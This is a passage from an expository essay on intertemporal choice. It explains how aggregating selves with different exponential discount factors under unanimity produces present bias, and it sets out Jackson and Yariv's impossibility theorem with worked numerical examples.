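# Time inconsistency when selves with different discounting are aggregated by the Pareto principle

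## Discounting, unanimity and three meanings of consistency over time

A person is time-inconsistent when the plan that is best today stops being best once its later steps come due. This can happen when the person has parts that differ in patience, one inclined to spend and another to save, even if each part's outlook is steady. To treat the parts fairly, an adviser must let more than one count and respect every wish they share. Whether the adviser can do this and still choose a plan that remains best depends on what "consistent" means. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) that it is impossible in one sense of the word. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, replied that it is possible in a narrower sense, provided that the weights on the parts change over time.

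### Streams and discount factors

A consumption stream is a list of what a person receives at each date, from now on. Write it $c = (c_0, c_1, c_2, \dots)$, with $c_0$ for today. The entries can stand for money spent, hours of rest or anything else that comes in amounts, and a utility function $u$ turns each amount into a number for how good it is when it arrives. The discount factor $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a benefit for each period of delay, so a higher factor means more patience. Someone who applies the same factor to every period of delay discounts exponentially, and values the whole stream at

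$$U(c) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^t u(c_t) = u(c_0) + \delta u(c_1) + \delta^2 u(c_2) + \dots$$

A person can have a benefit worth 10 units of utility today or one worth 12 tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, tomorrow's benefit is worth 10.8 today, so the person waits. With a factor of 0.5, it is worth only 6, so the person takes the 10. If both benefits come a hundred days later, both values shrink by the same multiple, $\delta^{100}$, where $\delta$ is the person's daily discount factor, so the choice stays the same in each case.

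These are units of utility, which differ from sums of money. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, credit Frank Ramsey with drawing the distinction in 1928. Anyone who can freely borrow and lend at 5 per cent should be equally pleased with an extra £100 now and an extra £105 in a year, however impatient they are, because they can swap one for the other. A choice between payments at different dates may therefore reveal the interest rate and very little about patience.

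Ericson and Laibson trace the exponential model to Ramsey and to Paul Samuelson's 1937 work. It was the standard model for much of the twentieth century, though they say plainly that it does not describe how people behave. This matters less for the question about inner parts, because if inconsistency arises even when every part discounts exponentially, it comes only from combining the parts.

Only exponential discounting produces the steadiness in the example. In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz showed that under any other discount function, the rate at which a person would trade consumption at one future date for consumption at another changes merely because time passes. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) restates the result, which is based on the assumption that the person applies the same function of delay at every date.

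### Rules for combining selves

An aggregation rule takes the preferences of several selves and returns one ranking of consumption streams. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, an earlier draft of the published paper, Jackson and Yariv (2011) represent this ranking with a collective utility function, which assigns each stream a number given the selves' preferences. The most familiar rule adds up the selves' utilities, each weighted by how much that self counts. Another ranks streams by the utility of the worst-off self.

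The Pareto principle, or unanimity, is the condition on such rules that if every self prefers one stream to another, the aggregate must too. Suppose a person has two selves, one with a discount factor of 0.9 and the other with a factor of 0.5. They disagree about whether 10 today is better than 12 tomorrow, so the principle does not rank those options. If tomorrow's benefit is 25 instead, it is worth 22.5 to the patient self and 12.5 to the impatient one. Both prefer to wait, so the aggregate must too. Jackson and Yariv describe unanimity as a minimal restriction, and violating it in this example would seem to serve neither self.

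A dictatorial rule follows one self and ignores the others. It trivially satisfies the Pareto principle, since the dictator shares any preference that all the selves hold. It is also as consistent over time as its dictator. So any claim that fairness and consistency conflict has to rule out dictatorship, which is a substantive assumption. Few people would defend a dictator in a committee, but the idea has more appeal within a single person, since plenty of people would gladly hand control to their patient side. The impatient side would then count for nothing, even where giving it what it wants would barely affect the patient side.

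Both conditions have a long history in voting theory. Kenneth Arrow used them in his impossibility theorem, where, in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, a dictator is an individual with whose strict preferences the social preferences must always agree. Jackson and Yariv use a weaker definition. They hold the selves' preferences fixed and ask whose preferences the aggregate follows, so a different self might have been the dictator if the selves' preferences had been different.

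### Motives at one moment, selves at different dates

"Selves" can mean two things, and results about one do not automatically carry over to the other.

Simultaneous motives are parts of one person that exist at the same moment and judge the same stream with different discount factors. The idea is ancient. Plato has Socrates describe the soul as a charioteer with two horses, one noble and one unruly. Jackson and Yariv's theorem covers such selves. They present it mainly as a result about groups, such as households and legislatures, but they list "different motives within one individual" among the applications. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Collective Time Preferences*, they conclude that a decision maker with several "personalities" must be time-inconsistent. In one respect, their model fits a single person better than a household. It assumes that all the selves consume the same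 stream, which is a simplification for a family but literally true for motives within one person.

Successive selves are the same person at different dates, each with its own preferences. Strotz studied them, and Peter Hammond later did so separately. The standard economic treatment, Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), models a consumer as a series of players in a game. Each player controls consumption in one period and must take into account what later players will do. In Laibson's example, a person wants this year to start saving hard next year, but when next year comes, wants to wait another year. People who foresee this may try to bind themselves. Strotz, whom Laibson quotes, chose to receive his academic salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, even though he lost some interest.

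Jackson and Yariv draw this contrast in a footnote that separates their setting from models of conflict between current and future selves. The difference affects what unanimity means. Simultaneous motives are all present at every decision, and each has preferences over everything still to come. Only one of the successive selves is present at a time, and when a later self arrives, part of the stream that earlier selves cared about is already in the past.

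The two readings overlap when someone combines their motives more than once. Suppose they form a single ranking on Monday and another on Tuesday. The two rankings can disagree, just as two successive selves can, even if no motive has changed. Combining the selves' preferences again at a later date, instead of following the earlier combined plan, is called re-aggregation. It can make the combined preferences inconsistent over time even when each self's own preferences are consistent.

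### Time consistency, time invariance and stationarity

Consistency over time is a property of a sequence of rankings, one for each date of decision. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, a survey of work on combining different degrees of patience, argues that the exponential model has hidden this. An exponential discounter's ranking on Tuesday is Monday's ranking with Monday's outcomes removed, so a single utility function seems to cover the person's whole life. A single function is not enough for most other ways of valuing the future, or for most aggregates.

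Millner and Heal define three properties of such sequences. In their notation, $h$ is the history of consumption up to the date of decision, and $V_h(c)$ is the value that a person with that history assigns to the future stream $c$. The stream $(a, c)$ begins with the outcome $a$ and continues with $c$, and the history $(h, a)$ is $h$ followed by $a$. Each definition holds for all histories, all first outcomes and all pairs of streams $c$ and $c'$.

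Time consistency means that a plan that is best today is still best when its later steps come due:

$$V_h(a, c) \ge V_h(a, c') \iff V_{(h,a)}(c) \ge V_{(h,a)}(c')$$

Time invariance means that the ranking of future streams, counted from the present, is the same at every date of evaluation:

$$V_h(c) \ge V_h(c') \iff V_{(h,a)}(c) \ge V_{(h,a)}(c')$$

Stationarity means that, at one date of evaluation, delaying two streams equally behind the same first outcome does not change their ranking:

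$$V_h(a, c) \ge V_h(a, c') \iff V_h(c) \ge V_h(c')$$

Suppose that on Monday a person chooses between 10 on Monday and 12 on Tuesday, and also between 10 on Tuesday and 12 on Wednesday. On Tuesday, they face the second choice again. If they are time-consistent, they make that choice the same way on both days. If they are time-invariant, they choose the same way between 10 now and 12 a day later on Monday as on Tuesday. Stationarity concerns only Monday's two choices and requires the person to take the 10 in both or the 12 in both.

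People have confused stationarity with time consistency for decades, although Tjalling Koopmans, who introduced stationarity in 1960, did not. In a passage that Millner and Heal quote, Koopmans and coauthors point out that their postulates concern only the ordering that guides present decisions. Stationarity does not guarantee that the ordering used a day later will resemble it.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, proved that any two of these properties imply the third. The definitions involve only three rankings of the streams $c$ and $c'$: today's ranking, today's ranking when both come after $a$, and tomorrow's ranking once $a$ has happened. Each property requires two of these rankings to agree. Suppose a person is time-consistent and time-invariant. By consistency, today's ranking of the delayed streams agrees with tomorrow's ranking. By invariance, tomorrow's ranking agrees with today's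 ranking of the undelayed streams. So today's two rankings agree, which is stationarity. A similar argument proves the other two cases. Halevy worked with single dated payments, and Millner and Heal observe that the argument also holds for whole streams.

It follows that a sequence of rankings can have all three properties, exactly one of them or none, but never exactly two.

### What it looks like when a property fails

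Halevy also notes that none of the properties implies any other. Pakhnin's survey shows this with three sequences of utility functions, each of which has only one of the three properties. Let $\delta$ be 0.9, and let $\beta$, an extra penalty on everything that is not immediate, be 0.5.

For the first example, suppose the penalty applies on Monday and never again. With Monday as date 0,

$$U_0 = u(c_0) + \beta\delta u(c_1) + \beta\delta^2 u(c_2) + \dots, \qquad U_1 = u(c_1) + \delta u(c_2) + \delta^2 u(c_3) + \dots$$

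and every later day follows the pattern of $U_1$. If the penalty returns each day, $U_0$ is unchanged but Tuesday's function becomes

$$U_1 = u(c_1) + \beta\delta u(c_2) + \beta\delta^2 u(c_3) + \dots$$

The remaining example has no penalty. Each day the person discounts exponentially but with a different factor, say 0.9 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday. The answers to the three questions are as follows, with the values the person compares in brackets.

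| Pattern of discounting | Asked on Monday: 10 on Monday or 12 on Tuesday? | Asked on Monday: 10 on Tuesday or 12 on Wednesday? | Asked on Tuesday: 10 on Tuesday or 12 on Wednesday? | Property that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on Monday only | Take 10 (10 against 5.4) | Wait (4.5 against 4.86) | Wait (10 against 10.8) | Time consistency |
| Penalty every day | Take 10 (10 against 5.4) | Wait (4.5 against 4.86) | Take 10 (10 against 5.4) | Time invariance |
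| New discount factor each day | Wait (10 against 10.8) | Wait (9 against 9.72) | Take 10 (10 against 6) | Stationarity |

The person with a penalty on Monday only is impatient that day, but they will carry out the plan they make then for the rest of the week. They are therefore time-consistent, even though their discounting on Monday is not exponential. This does not contradict Strotz, because his result assumes that a person applies the same function of delay every day, and this person stops applying Monday's function when Tuesday comes.

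Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives the present and the periods after it the weights $1, \beta\delta, \beta\delta^2, \beta\delta^3$ and so on, and the person applies these weights afresh each day. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised it in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next, and Laibson turned it into a model of conflict within one person. It is the simplest formula for present bias, which is greater impatience about a delay that starts now than about an equal delay that starts later. With $\beta = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.99$, the values Laibson uses for a graph, a person looking ahead from Monday counts a benefit on Wednesday as 99 per cent of the same benefit on Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, the person counts it as about 59 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of someone who sincerely plans to save for retirement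 but at each opportunity prefers one more trivial indulgence first.

Calling this person changeable is odd, because they give the same answer every morning when asked whether they would like 10 now or 12 tomorrow. Their preferences are time-invariant, and because their ranking is not stationary, this invariance leads them to abandon their plans.

A person can break a plan and still have consistent preferences. Suppose someone decides on Monday to go running on Tuesday, then twists an ankle and stays at home. Ericson and Laibson define consistency for preferences that already take such circumstances into account, so this person is consistent if they would have said on Monday that they should stay in with a twisted ankle. Ericson and Laibson apply the same reasoning to temptation. A person may pick ice cream for today and kale for tomorrow because ice cream within reach is tempting and tomorrow's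 ice cream is not. In some models, that person's choices reverse while the underlying preferences stay consistent.

### Is time invariance harmless?

Invariance can fail even when a person's tastes stay the same, though it looks like the most innocuous of the three properties and Halevy remarks that most of the literature has assumed it without comment. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in a blog post called *Time consistency and stationarity*. Someone enjoys a glass of wine now and then, but not every day. They had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so they would like one today. They also know that they will drink wine in nine days' time, so they would rather have none on the tenth day. This violates stationarity, because they prefer wine to no wine today but have the opposite preference for ten days on. When the tenth day comes, they still prefer to go without,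 so their earlier and later selves agree. By Halevy's result invariance must then fail, and it does, because the person wants wine that day when asked today but not when asked on the tenth day. Their taste is the same on both days, but their choice also depends on whether they drank wine the day before.

Schwarz takes this as an objection to Halevy's set-up, in which people compare single dated payments. Schwarz argues that such comparisons make sense only if it does not matter what else happens before and after, whereas Halevy says that the analysis imposes no such restriction. The objection seems right about wine, but it does not apply to the selves in Jackson and Yariv's theorem, who are exponential discounters. They add up each date's utility separately, so yesterday's glass does not affect the value of today's. Still, the objection shows that a person can violate time invariance for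 good reasons.

Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency includes time invariance. Their main condition is that $V(c) > V(c')$ exactly when $V(a, c) > V(a, c')$, for any common first outcome $a$. This is the formula for stationarity, except that their $V$ doesn't depend on the date or history, so the same function applies every day. Millner and Heal point out that the condition therefore combines stationarity with time invariance. An aggregate that meets it is stationary, time-invariant and time-consistent, but one that fails it may still be time-consistent in the sense that nobody later overturns the plan. Jackson and Yariv nearly concede this in a footnote, where they say the two ideas of consistency are similar whenever the person evaluates streams the same way in each period.

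A lone exponential discounter's preferences are stationary, time consistent and time invariant, so the choice of definition makes no difference. It matters when there are two motives with different discount factors. Koopmans's work implies that a stationary ranking that adds up separate values for each date can contain only one discount factor, so an additive ranking that reflects both motives cannot be stationary. By Halevy's result, it must then violate time consistency or time invariance. Millner and Heal argue that the motives' own preferences cannot determine which property to give up, since the two coincide for each motive alone, and that the choice is ultimately normative.

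## How a weighted sum of steady discounters becomes present-biased

The obvious way to combine two selves' preferences is to add their utilities. Jackson and Yariv show that this sum can be present-biased even when each self discounts steadily. Their example is a couple, Constantine and Patience, who share all their consumption and get the same utility from it when it occurs. The two could equally be motives in one person. Constantine's discount factor is 0.5, Patience's is 0.8, and their utilities have equal weight.

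Suppose they can have 10 units of utility now or 15 in the next period. The 10 is worth 10 to each of them, or 20 in total. The 15 is worth 7.5 to Constantine and 12 to Patience, or 19.5 in total, so the couple takes the 10. If both rewards come one period later, the 10 is worth 5 to Constantine and 8 to Patience, or 13 in total. The 15 is worth 3.75 and 9.6, or 13.35 in total, so the couple would rather wait for the 15. They would also wait at every longer delay.

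Neither of them would ever reverse alone. Constantine always takes the 10 and Patience always waits, because delaying both options equally shrinks their values to each person by the same factor. But the difference between those values shrinks faster for Constantine than for Patience. When the 10 is available now, waiting lowers the value to Constantine by 2.5 and raises it for Patience by 2. When both options are one period further off, the figures are 1.25 and 1.6, and a period after that they are 0.625 and 1.28.

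The couple's two judgements violate stationarity, but both were made on the same day, so no plan has been broken yet. The couple breaks a plan only if they add up their utilities again in the next period, with equal weights. They had planned to wait for the 15, but the 10 is now immediate, and taking it again gives a total of 20, against 19.5 for waiting. Jackson and Yariv assume this happens by using the same collective utility function at every date.

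### Why the group grows more patient with delay

Give each self $i$ a discount factor $\delta_i$ and a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. If all the selves share the utility function $u$, the weighted sum of their utilities is

$$V(c) = \sum_i w_i \sum_t \delta_i^t u(c_t) = \sum_t D(t)\,u(c_t), \qquad D(t) = \sum_i w_i \delta_i^t.$$

The group therefore discounts a benefit at delay $t$ by the average of the selves' discounts at that delay. Its discount factor from one period to the next is

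$$f(t) = \frac{D(t+1)}{D(t)} = \sum_i p_i(t)\,\delta_i, \qquad p_i(t) = \frac{w_i\delta_i^t}{\sum_j w_j\delta_j^t}.$$

This is a weighted average of the individual factors, but the shares $p_i(t)$ depend on the delay. They start at the original weights and move towards the patient selves, whose valuations of distant benefits shrink more slowly. For Constantine and Patience the numbers are:

| Delay before the earlier reward | Patience's share | Couple's discount factor for the next period |
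|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.650 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.685 |
| 2 | 72% | 0.716 |
| 5 | 91% | 0.774 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.797 |

The couple prefers 15 to an earlier 10 whenever its discount factor is above two-thirds, and the factor crosses two-thirds between the first and second rows.

A little algebra gives the size of each step. The next factor, $f(t+1)$, equals $\sum_i p_i(t)\delta_i^2 / \sum_i p_i(t)\delta_i$, and subtracting $f(t)$ leaves

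$$f(t+1) - f(t) = \frac{\text{variance of the } \delta_i \text{ under the shares } p_i(t)}{f(t)}.$$

The variance is positive as long as two selves with different factors both have some weight, so the group's factor always rises with delay. It approaches the factor of the most patient self with any weight. If Patience had only 1 per cent of the weight, the couple would start out almost as impatient as Constantine, with a factor of 0.503. At a delay of ten periods, Patience's share would have grown to 53 per cent.

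Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, published the general result that a weighted sum of exponential discounters who differ in patience is always present-biased. They call a group present-biased if delaying both options equally never reverses its preference for a larger, later reward but does, for some pairs of rewards, reverse its preference for the earlier one. The shared utility function matters because without it the group's valuation doesn't split into a discount for each date and a common value for the reward.

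### Two familiar curves

Psychologists often describe people's discounting with a hyperbola, in which the value of a benefit falls in proportion to $1/(1+kt)$ for some constant $k$. Jackson and Yariv obtain this curve from steady selves. If there is a very large number of them, with discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1 and equal weights, the sum becomes an integral:

$$D(t) = \int_0^1 \delta^t\, d\delta = \frac{1}{1+t}.$$

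The group's discount factor is 1/2 for the first period, 2/3 for the second, 3/4 for the third, and so on, approaching 1 because some selves are arbitrarily close to perfectly patient.

The exact curve depends on how one scales the selves' utilities. A patient self assigns a larger total value to the same long stream, so adding raw totals gives patient selves more weight, as Jackson and Yariv point out. Multiplying each self's utility by $1-\delta$ corrects for this by making a constant stream worth the same to everyone. The even spread then gives $2/((1+t)(2+t))$, which is steeper and no longer a simple hyperbola, but is still present-biased.

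Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, with its single extra penalty $\beta$ on everything that is not immediate, needs only two selves. Let one have a discount factor of 0, so that it cares only about today, and give it the weight $1-\beta$. Let the other have the factor $\delta$ and the weight $\beta$. The weighted sum is

$$u(c_0) + \beta\delta u(c_1) + \beta\delta^2 u(c_2) + \dots$$

which is the quasi-hyperbolic formula. Jackson and Yariv give a variant in which the impetuous self wants something today but doesn't care how much. The group then behaves as if putting off all of today's consumption carried a fixed cost, and discounts exponentially apart from that.

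### Why unanimity leads to a weighted sum

Within a large class of rules, a fair adviser has no alternative to adding up the selves' utilities. In their Proposition 2, Jackson and Yariv prove that a ranking of the form $\sum_t d_t u(c_t)$, where the numbers $d_t$ can follow any pattern over time, respects unanimity only if the $d_t$ are a weighted sum of the selves' own discounts, $d_t = \sum_i w_i\delta_i^t$, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. The aggregate is therefore either dictatorial or present-biased.

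Let $x_t$ be the first stream's utility minus the second's at date $t$. Self $i$ prefers the first stream if $\sum_t \delta_i^t x_t$ is positive, and the aggregate prefers it if $\sum_t d_t x_t$ is positive. If the $d_t$ are not a weighted sum of the selves' discounts, one can choose the differences so that every self's total is positive and the aggregate's is negative. The aggregate then prefers the second stream even though every self prefers the first.

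Sometimes it is easy to find a pair of streams that an adviser with a constant factor ranks against the preferences of both Constantine and Patience. With a factor of 0.9, the adviser would choose 12 in the next period over 10 now, since the 12 would be worth 10.8. But it is worth only 6 to Constantine and 9.6 to Patience, so both would rather have the 10. A compromise factor of 0.65, the average of theirs, gives the first three dates the values 1, 0.65 and 0.4225, whereas weighting the two people equally gives 1, 0.65 and 0.445. Only equal weights match the first two values, so no weighted sum matches all three. There must therefore be streams on which an adviser using 0.65 also overrules them both.

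Jackson and Yariv assume that the selves and the aggregate share one utility function, that this function can take any value on the number line, and that the aggregate adds up separate values for each date. The second assumption can be weakened to a narrower range of utilities, because one can shrink all the differences $x_t$ in proportion without changing anyone's preference. The third does restrict the result, because it excludes some rules that respect unanimity, such as ranking streams by the utility of the worst-off self. Proposition 2 does not apply to these rules, so Jackson and Yariv need their impossibility theorem for them.

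John Harsanyi derived weighted sums in 1955 from assumptions about gambles. He assumed that each person and the aggregate rank gambles by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes' utilities. His only other assumption was Pareto indifference, which means that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the aggregate. It follows that the aggregate's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant.

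Under Pareto indifference, the aggregate's value for a gamble can depend only on the individuals' expected utilities from that gamble. Under expected utility, each individual and the aggregate value an even gamble between two outcomes at the midpoint of the outcomes' values. A function of the individuals' expected utilities that preserves midpoints in this way must be a weighted sum. Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, since an aggregate that always reverses one individual's preferences would satisfy it. Requiring the aggregate to share any unanimous strict preference rules out negative weights.

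If the selves are exponential discounters and the gambles are over consumption streams, Harsanyi's theorem gives the weighted sum from which present bias followed. The theorem allows the selves' utility functions to differ, and it need not assume that the aggregate is additive over time, because the aggregate inherits this property from the selves. But it requires each self's discounted sum to describe its attitude to risk as well as its patience. It also excludes the worst-off rule. Suppose one stream gives the first self a utility of 1 and the second 0, and another does the reverse. Tossing a fair coin between them gives each self an expected utility of 0.5. Someone who ranks options by the worst-off self's expected utility therefore prefers the toss to either stream, which an expected-utility maximiser never does. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that preferring the toss can be reasonable,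 because it gives both people a fair chance. This objection has force for separate people, but it is harder to see why a motive within one person would be owed a fair chance.

Neither theorem determines what the weights should be. Because both concern a ranking made at one date, they also don't imply that tomorrow's weights must equal today's.

### From public investment to gamma discounting

Economists encountered this problem long before anyone applied it to inner motives. Governments have to choose between projects whose costs and benefits fall at different times. Feldstein's *The Social Time Preference Discount Rate in Cost Benefit Analysis* (1964) gives the example of nuclear and conventional power, one of which costs more to build and less to run. Jackson and Yariv credit Feldstein and Stephen Marglin (1963) with noticing how hard it is to find a single constant discount rate for a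 society whose members differ in patience. A discount rate $r$ corresponds to a discount factor of $e^{-r}$ per year, so a higher rate means less patience.

Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, estimated the effect using a survey of 2,160 economists. Even if they all believed in a constant rate, the spread of their answers made society's effective rate fall substantially over time. The name comes from the gamma distribution, which Weitzman used to describe the spread. Weitzman (2009), in *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting*, explains that the effective rate starts at the average and falls towards the lowest, because values discounted at higher rates shrink faster and so contribute less and less to the weighted sum. With equal weights on 1 per cent and 7 per cent, discounting at the average rate of 4 per cent makes £100 in a century worth £1.83 today. Averaging the two discounted values instead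 makes it worth £18.44, equivalent to a constant rate of about 1.7 per cent.

The algebra is the same as for Constantine and Patience, but the economists disagreed about which rate is right, and Weitzman's later model concerns uncertainty about the future productivity of capital. One can hope to settle such a question, but Constantine is not mistaken about anything. *Gamma discounters are short-termist* (Gollier, 2016) reports that the UK, France and Norway use Weitzman's rule for long-term policy, but argues that no social preference of the standard discounted-expected-utility kind supports it in general.

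Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, return to differences in taste, but let each member consume separately. The group efficiently divides what it has at each date, so nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Impatient members consume more early on, and patient members consume more later. Gollier and Zeckhauser show that the group's discount rate is an average of the members' rates, weighted by how well each tolerates ups and downs in consumption. If, as is commonly assumed, people tolerate these better when they consume more, the patient members' weights grow as their consumption does, and the group's rate falls.

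In one example, two members have discount rates of 20 and 5 per cent and tolerate fluctuations in consumption very well. The impatient member does nearly all the consuming at first and the patient one does later, so the group's rate stays near 20 per cent for about nine years and then drops quickly towards 5. In another example, the members' rates average 5 per cent, but the group's rate starts at 7.5 per cent because the impatient members begin with the largest shares. It falls to 5 per cent after 20 years and keeps falling. *Discounting under disagreement* extends the analysis to a group that manages a productive resource and finds that the group's long-run rate is that of its most patient member.

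This mechanism does not apply to motives within one person, because they share the same consumption at every date. If the person acts on the impatient motive and spends the money, it cannot also be saved for the patient one. Jackson and Yariv's version does apply, because Jackson and Yariv assume that everyone consumes the same stream.

### Selves who are already present-biased

Parts of a person need not discount exponentially. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2016), in *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience*, ask what happens if the members' own discount rates fall with delay. Let $r_i(t)$ be member $i$'s rate at delay $t$ and $r(t)$ the group's. Their calculation comes down to

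$$r'(t) = \text{average of the members' } r_i'(t) \;-\; \text{variance of the members' } r_i(t),$$

where the average and variance use each member's share of the group's valuation at that delay. The group's rate falls because the members' rates fall, and it falls further because they differ. With exponential members the first term is zero and only the disagreement remains.

Anchugina and colleagues compare members by how fast each one's discount rate falls in proportion to its level. They prove that, by this measure, the group's rate falls at least as fast as the slowest-falling member's rate, and strictly faster at any delay where the members' rates differ. The result holds even if the members are not present-biased. If they all grow more impatient with delay, the two terms have opposite signs, and the group can still grow more patient.

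If each member discounts hyperbolically, by $1/(1+h_it)$, even the less patient members keep a share of the weighted sum at long delays. Each member's discount factor is then close to $1/(h_it)$, so all of them shrink in the same proportion and their shares become nearly constant. The group's own hyperbolic rate approaches the harmonic mean of the $h_i$, the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. For three equally weighted members with rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the group's rate approaches about 0.016, and the members' shares approach about 55, 27 and 18 per cent. If the members discounted exponentially instead, the share of anyone less patient than the most patient member would shrink towards zero.

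### Present bias in a single person

Jackson and Yariv suggest that these results may explain why individuals are time-inconsistent. The explanation does not assume that any part of the person is inconsistent or has a special weakness for the present. It also predicts that a weighted sum of steady parts with a common utility function can only become more patient with delay, so a person who becomes less patient cannot be such a sum.

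But we cannot infer from a person's present bias that they have several inner selves. As Anchugina and colleagues note, a single self who is unsure how to discount averages the possibilities in the same way. Suppose someone faces a constant yearly risk of death but doesn't know how high it is. Averaging over the possible risks produces a falling discount rate, and a suitable mixture produces hyperbolic discounting. This person looks just like a divided one on the day they make a plan, but they need not break the plan later. Surviving another year is evidence that the risk is low, and it shifts their probabilities by exactly the amount that keeps the original plan best. Constantine and Patience get no such evidence by waiting, so if they have equal weight again next year, they will change the plan.

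Similarly, an economist who pools the choices of many steady discounters and estimates one set of preferences for all of them may find present bias that none of them has. Evidence for or against the inner-parts explanation therefore has to come from the same person's choices at several delays, and preferably at several dates.

A further difficulty is that the present bias is small unless the parts differ a great deal. If a person's parts have discount factors of 0.8 and 0.9 and equal weights, their combined factor is 0.850 for the first period and 0.853 for the second, a change that few experiments could detect. Matching Laibson's values of $\beta = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.99$ exactly with a weighted sum of steady parts requires putting 40 per cent of the weight on a part that cares about nothing after the present period.

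## Jackson and Yariv's impossibility theorem

A weighted sum of Constantine's and Patience's utilities grows more patient with delay, so it fails Jackson and Yariv's test of time consistency. Their main theorem shows that, among smooth rules that respect unanimity, only a rule that takes its discount factor from one of the selves passes the test. The theorem also covers smooth rules that multiply the two utilities instead of adding them, or that give extra weight to whichever self is doing worse.

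### What the theorem states

Each self $i$ has a discount factor $\delta_i$ between 0 and 1 and a smooth, increasing utility function $u_i$, which may differ from the other selves'. All of them consume the same stream. A collective utility function $V$ gives every stream a number, and the theorem makes three assumptions about it:

- $V$ is smooth (twice continuously differentiable).
- $V$ respects unanimity.
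- $V$ is "time consistent" in Jackson and Yariv's sense, which combines stationarity, for a $V$ that stays the same at every date, with independence. Independence means that if two streams are identical over some stretch of dates, changing what they share there does not affect their ranking.

It follows that, for some self $i$ and some smooth, increasing function $u$, the aggregate ranks streams by

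$$V(c) = \sum_t \delta_i^t\, u(c_t).$$

The aggregate is therefore an exponential discounter with the same discount factor as one of the selves. If all the selves have different factors, $u$ must be that self's utility function, apart from the choice of units and zero point, so the rule is dictatorial. If several selves share the factor, $u$ can combine their utility functions, but it gives no weight to those of the other selves.

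Independence is irrelevant to time consistency here, as Millner and Heal point out, but it is still a real restriction. An occasional wine drinker violates it, because whether they want a glass today depends on whether they had one yesterday.

A rule that multiplies the two selves' utilities fails the test. Suppose Constantine's discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8, and the adviser can give them 10 units of utility now or 15.5 in the next period. The first option gives $10 \times 10 = 100$ and the second gives $7.75 \times 12.4 = 96.1$, so the adviser chooses the 10. If both options are delayed by one period and both include 100 units in the first period, the products become $105 \times 108 = 11{,}340$ and $103.875 \times 109.92 \approx 11{,}418$, so the adviser chooses the 15.5. The 100 units reverse the choice even though both options include them.

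Ranking streams by the worst-off self fails too, although this rule is not smooth and so falls outside the theorem as stated. If utilities are never negative, Constantine values every stream at most as highly as Patience does, so the rule ranks streams as Constantine does. Multiplying each self's utility by $1-\delta_i$ lets Patience's utility affect the ranking. Then 10 now is worth 5 to Constantine and 2 to Patience, while 15 in the next period is worth 3.75 and 2.4. The lower value is 2 for the 10 and 2.4 for the 15, so the adviser waits. If both rewards come two periods later, the 10 is worth 1.25 and 1.28, and the 15 is worth 0.94 and 1.54. The lower value is now 1.25 for the 10 and 0.94 for the 15, so the adviser takes the 10. This adviser becomes less patient as the rewards move further into the future, whereas one who uses a weighted sum becomes more patient.

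### Koopmans's theorem leaves one discount factor

Jackson and Yariv's proof starts from Koopmans (1960), *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, which showed that a few simple postulates about the ranking of infinite streams imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. The proof uses the part of this work which implies that a continuous $V$ is stationary and independent only if it is a discounted sum with a single discount factor.

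Independence makes the ranking additive. The value of a stream is then $v_0(c_0) + v_1(c_1) + v_2(c_2) + \dots$, possibly with a different function for each date. Stationarity ties these functions together. Putting the same outcome in front of two streams moves everything else back by one date, so

$$v_1(c_0) + v_2(c_1) + v_3(c_2) + \dots \quad\text{must rank streams exactly as}\quad v_0(c_0) + v_1(c_1) + v_2(c_2) + \dots$$

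does. Two sums of this form produce the same ranking only if one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from added constants. Call the multiple $\delta$. Then $v_1$ is $\delta$ times $v_0$, $v_2$ is $\delta$ times $v_1$, and so on, which gives $v_t = \delta^t u$ for every date.

Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, show that a much weaker independence condition is enough. They require only that the trade-off between today and tomorrow does not depend on what comes later, and stationarity extends this to all other dates. They also specify which streams the ranking covers, which Koopmans never did, and remove his postulates' unintended implication that utility must be bounded. That implication does no harm here, because Jackson and Yariv let consumption vary only between 0 and 1, and a continuous utility function is always bounded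 on that range.

### Why a compromise factor fails

The next step is to show that unanimity requires $\delta$ to be one of the selves' own factors. This is easy to show if $\delta$ lies outside their range. An adviser with a factor of 0.9, as in the earlier example, is too patient for both Constantine and Patience. An adviser with a factor of 0.4 values 22 in the next period at 8.8, and so chooses 10 now. Both selves would rather wait, because the 22 is worth 11 to Constantine and 17.6 to Patience.

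Jackson and Yariv saw that choices involving three dates can count against a compromise factor between 0.5 and 0.8, although choices involving only two dates cannot. A self who is less patient than the adviser will give up a lot in the middle period to have more now, even if some of what it gives up goes to the last period, which it hardly values. A more patient self will make the same sacrifice to have more in the last period. Moving consumption from the middle period to the first and last can therefore please both selves but displease an adviser whose patience lies between theirs.

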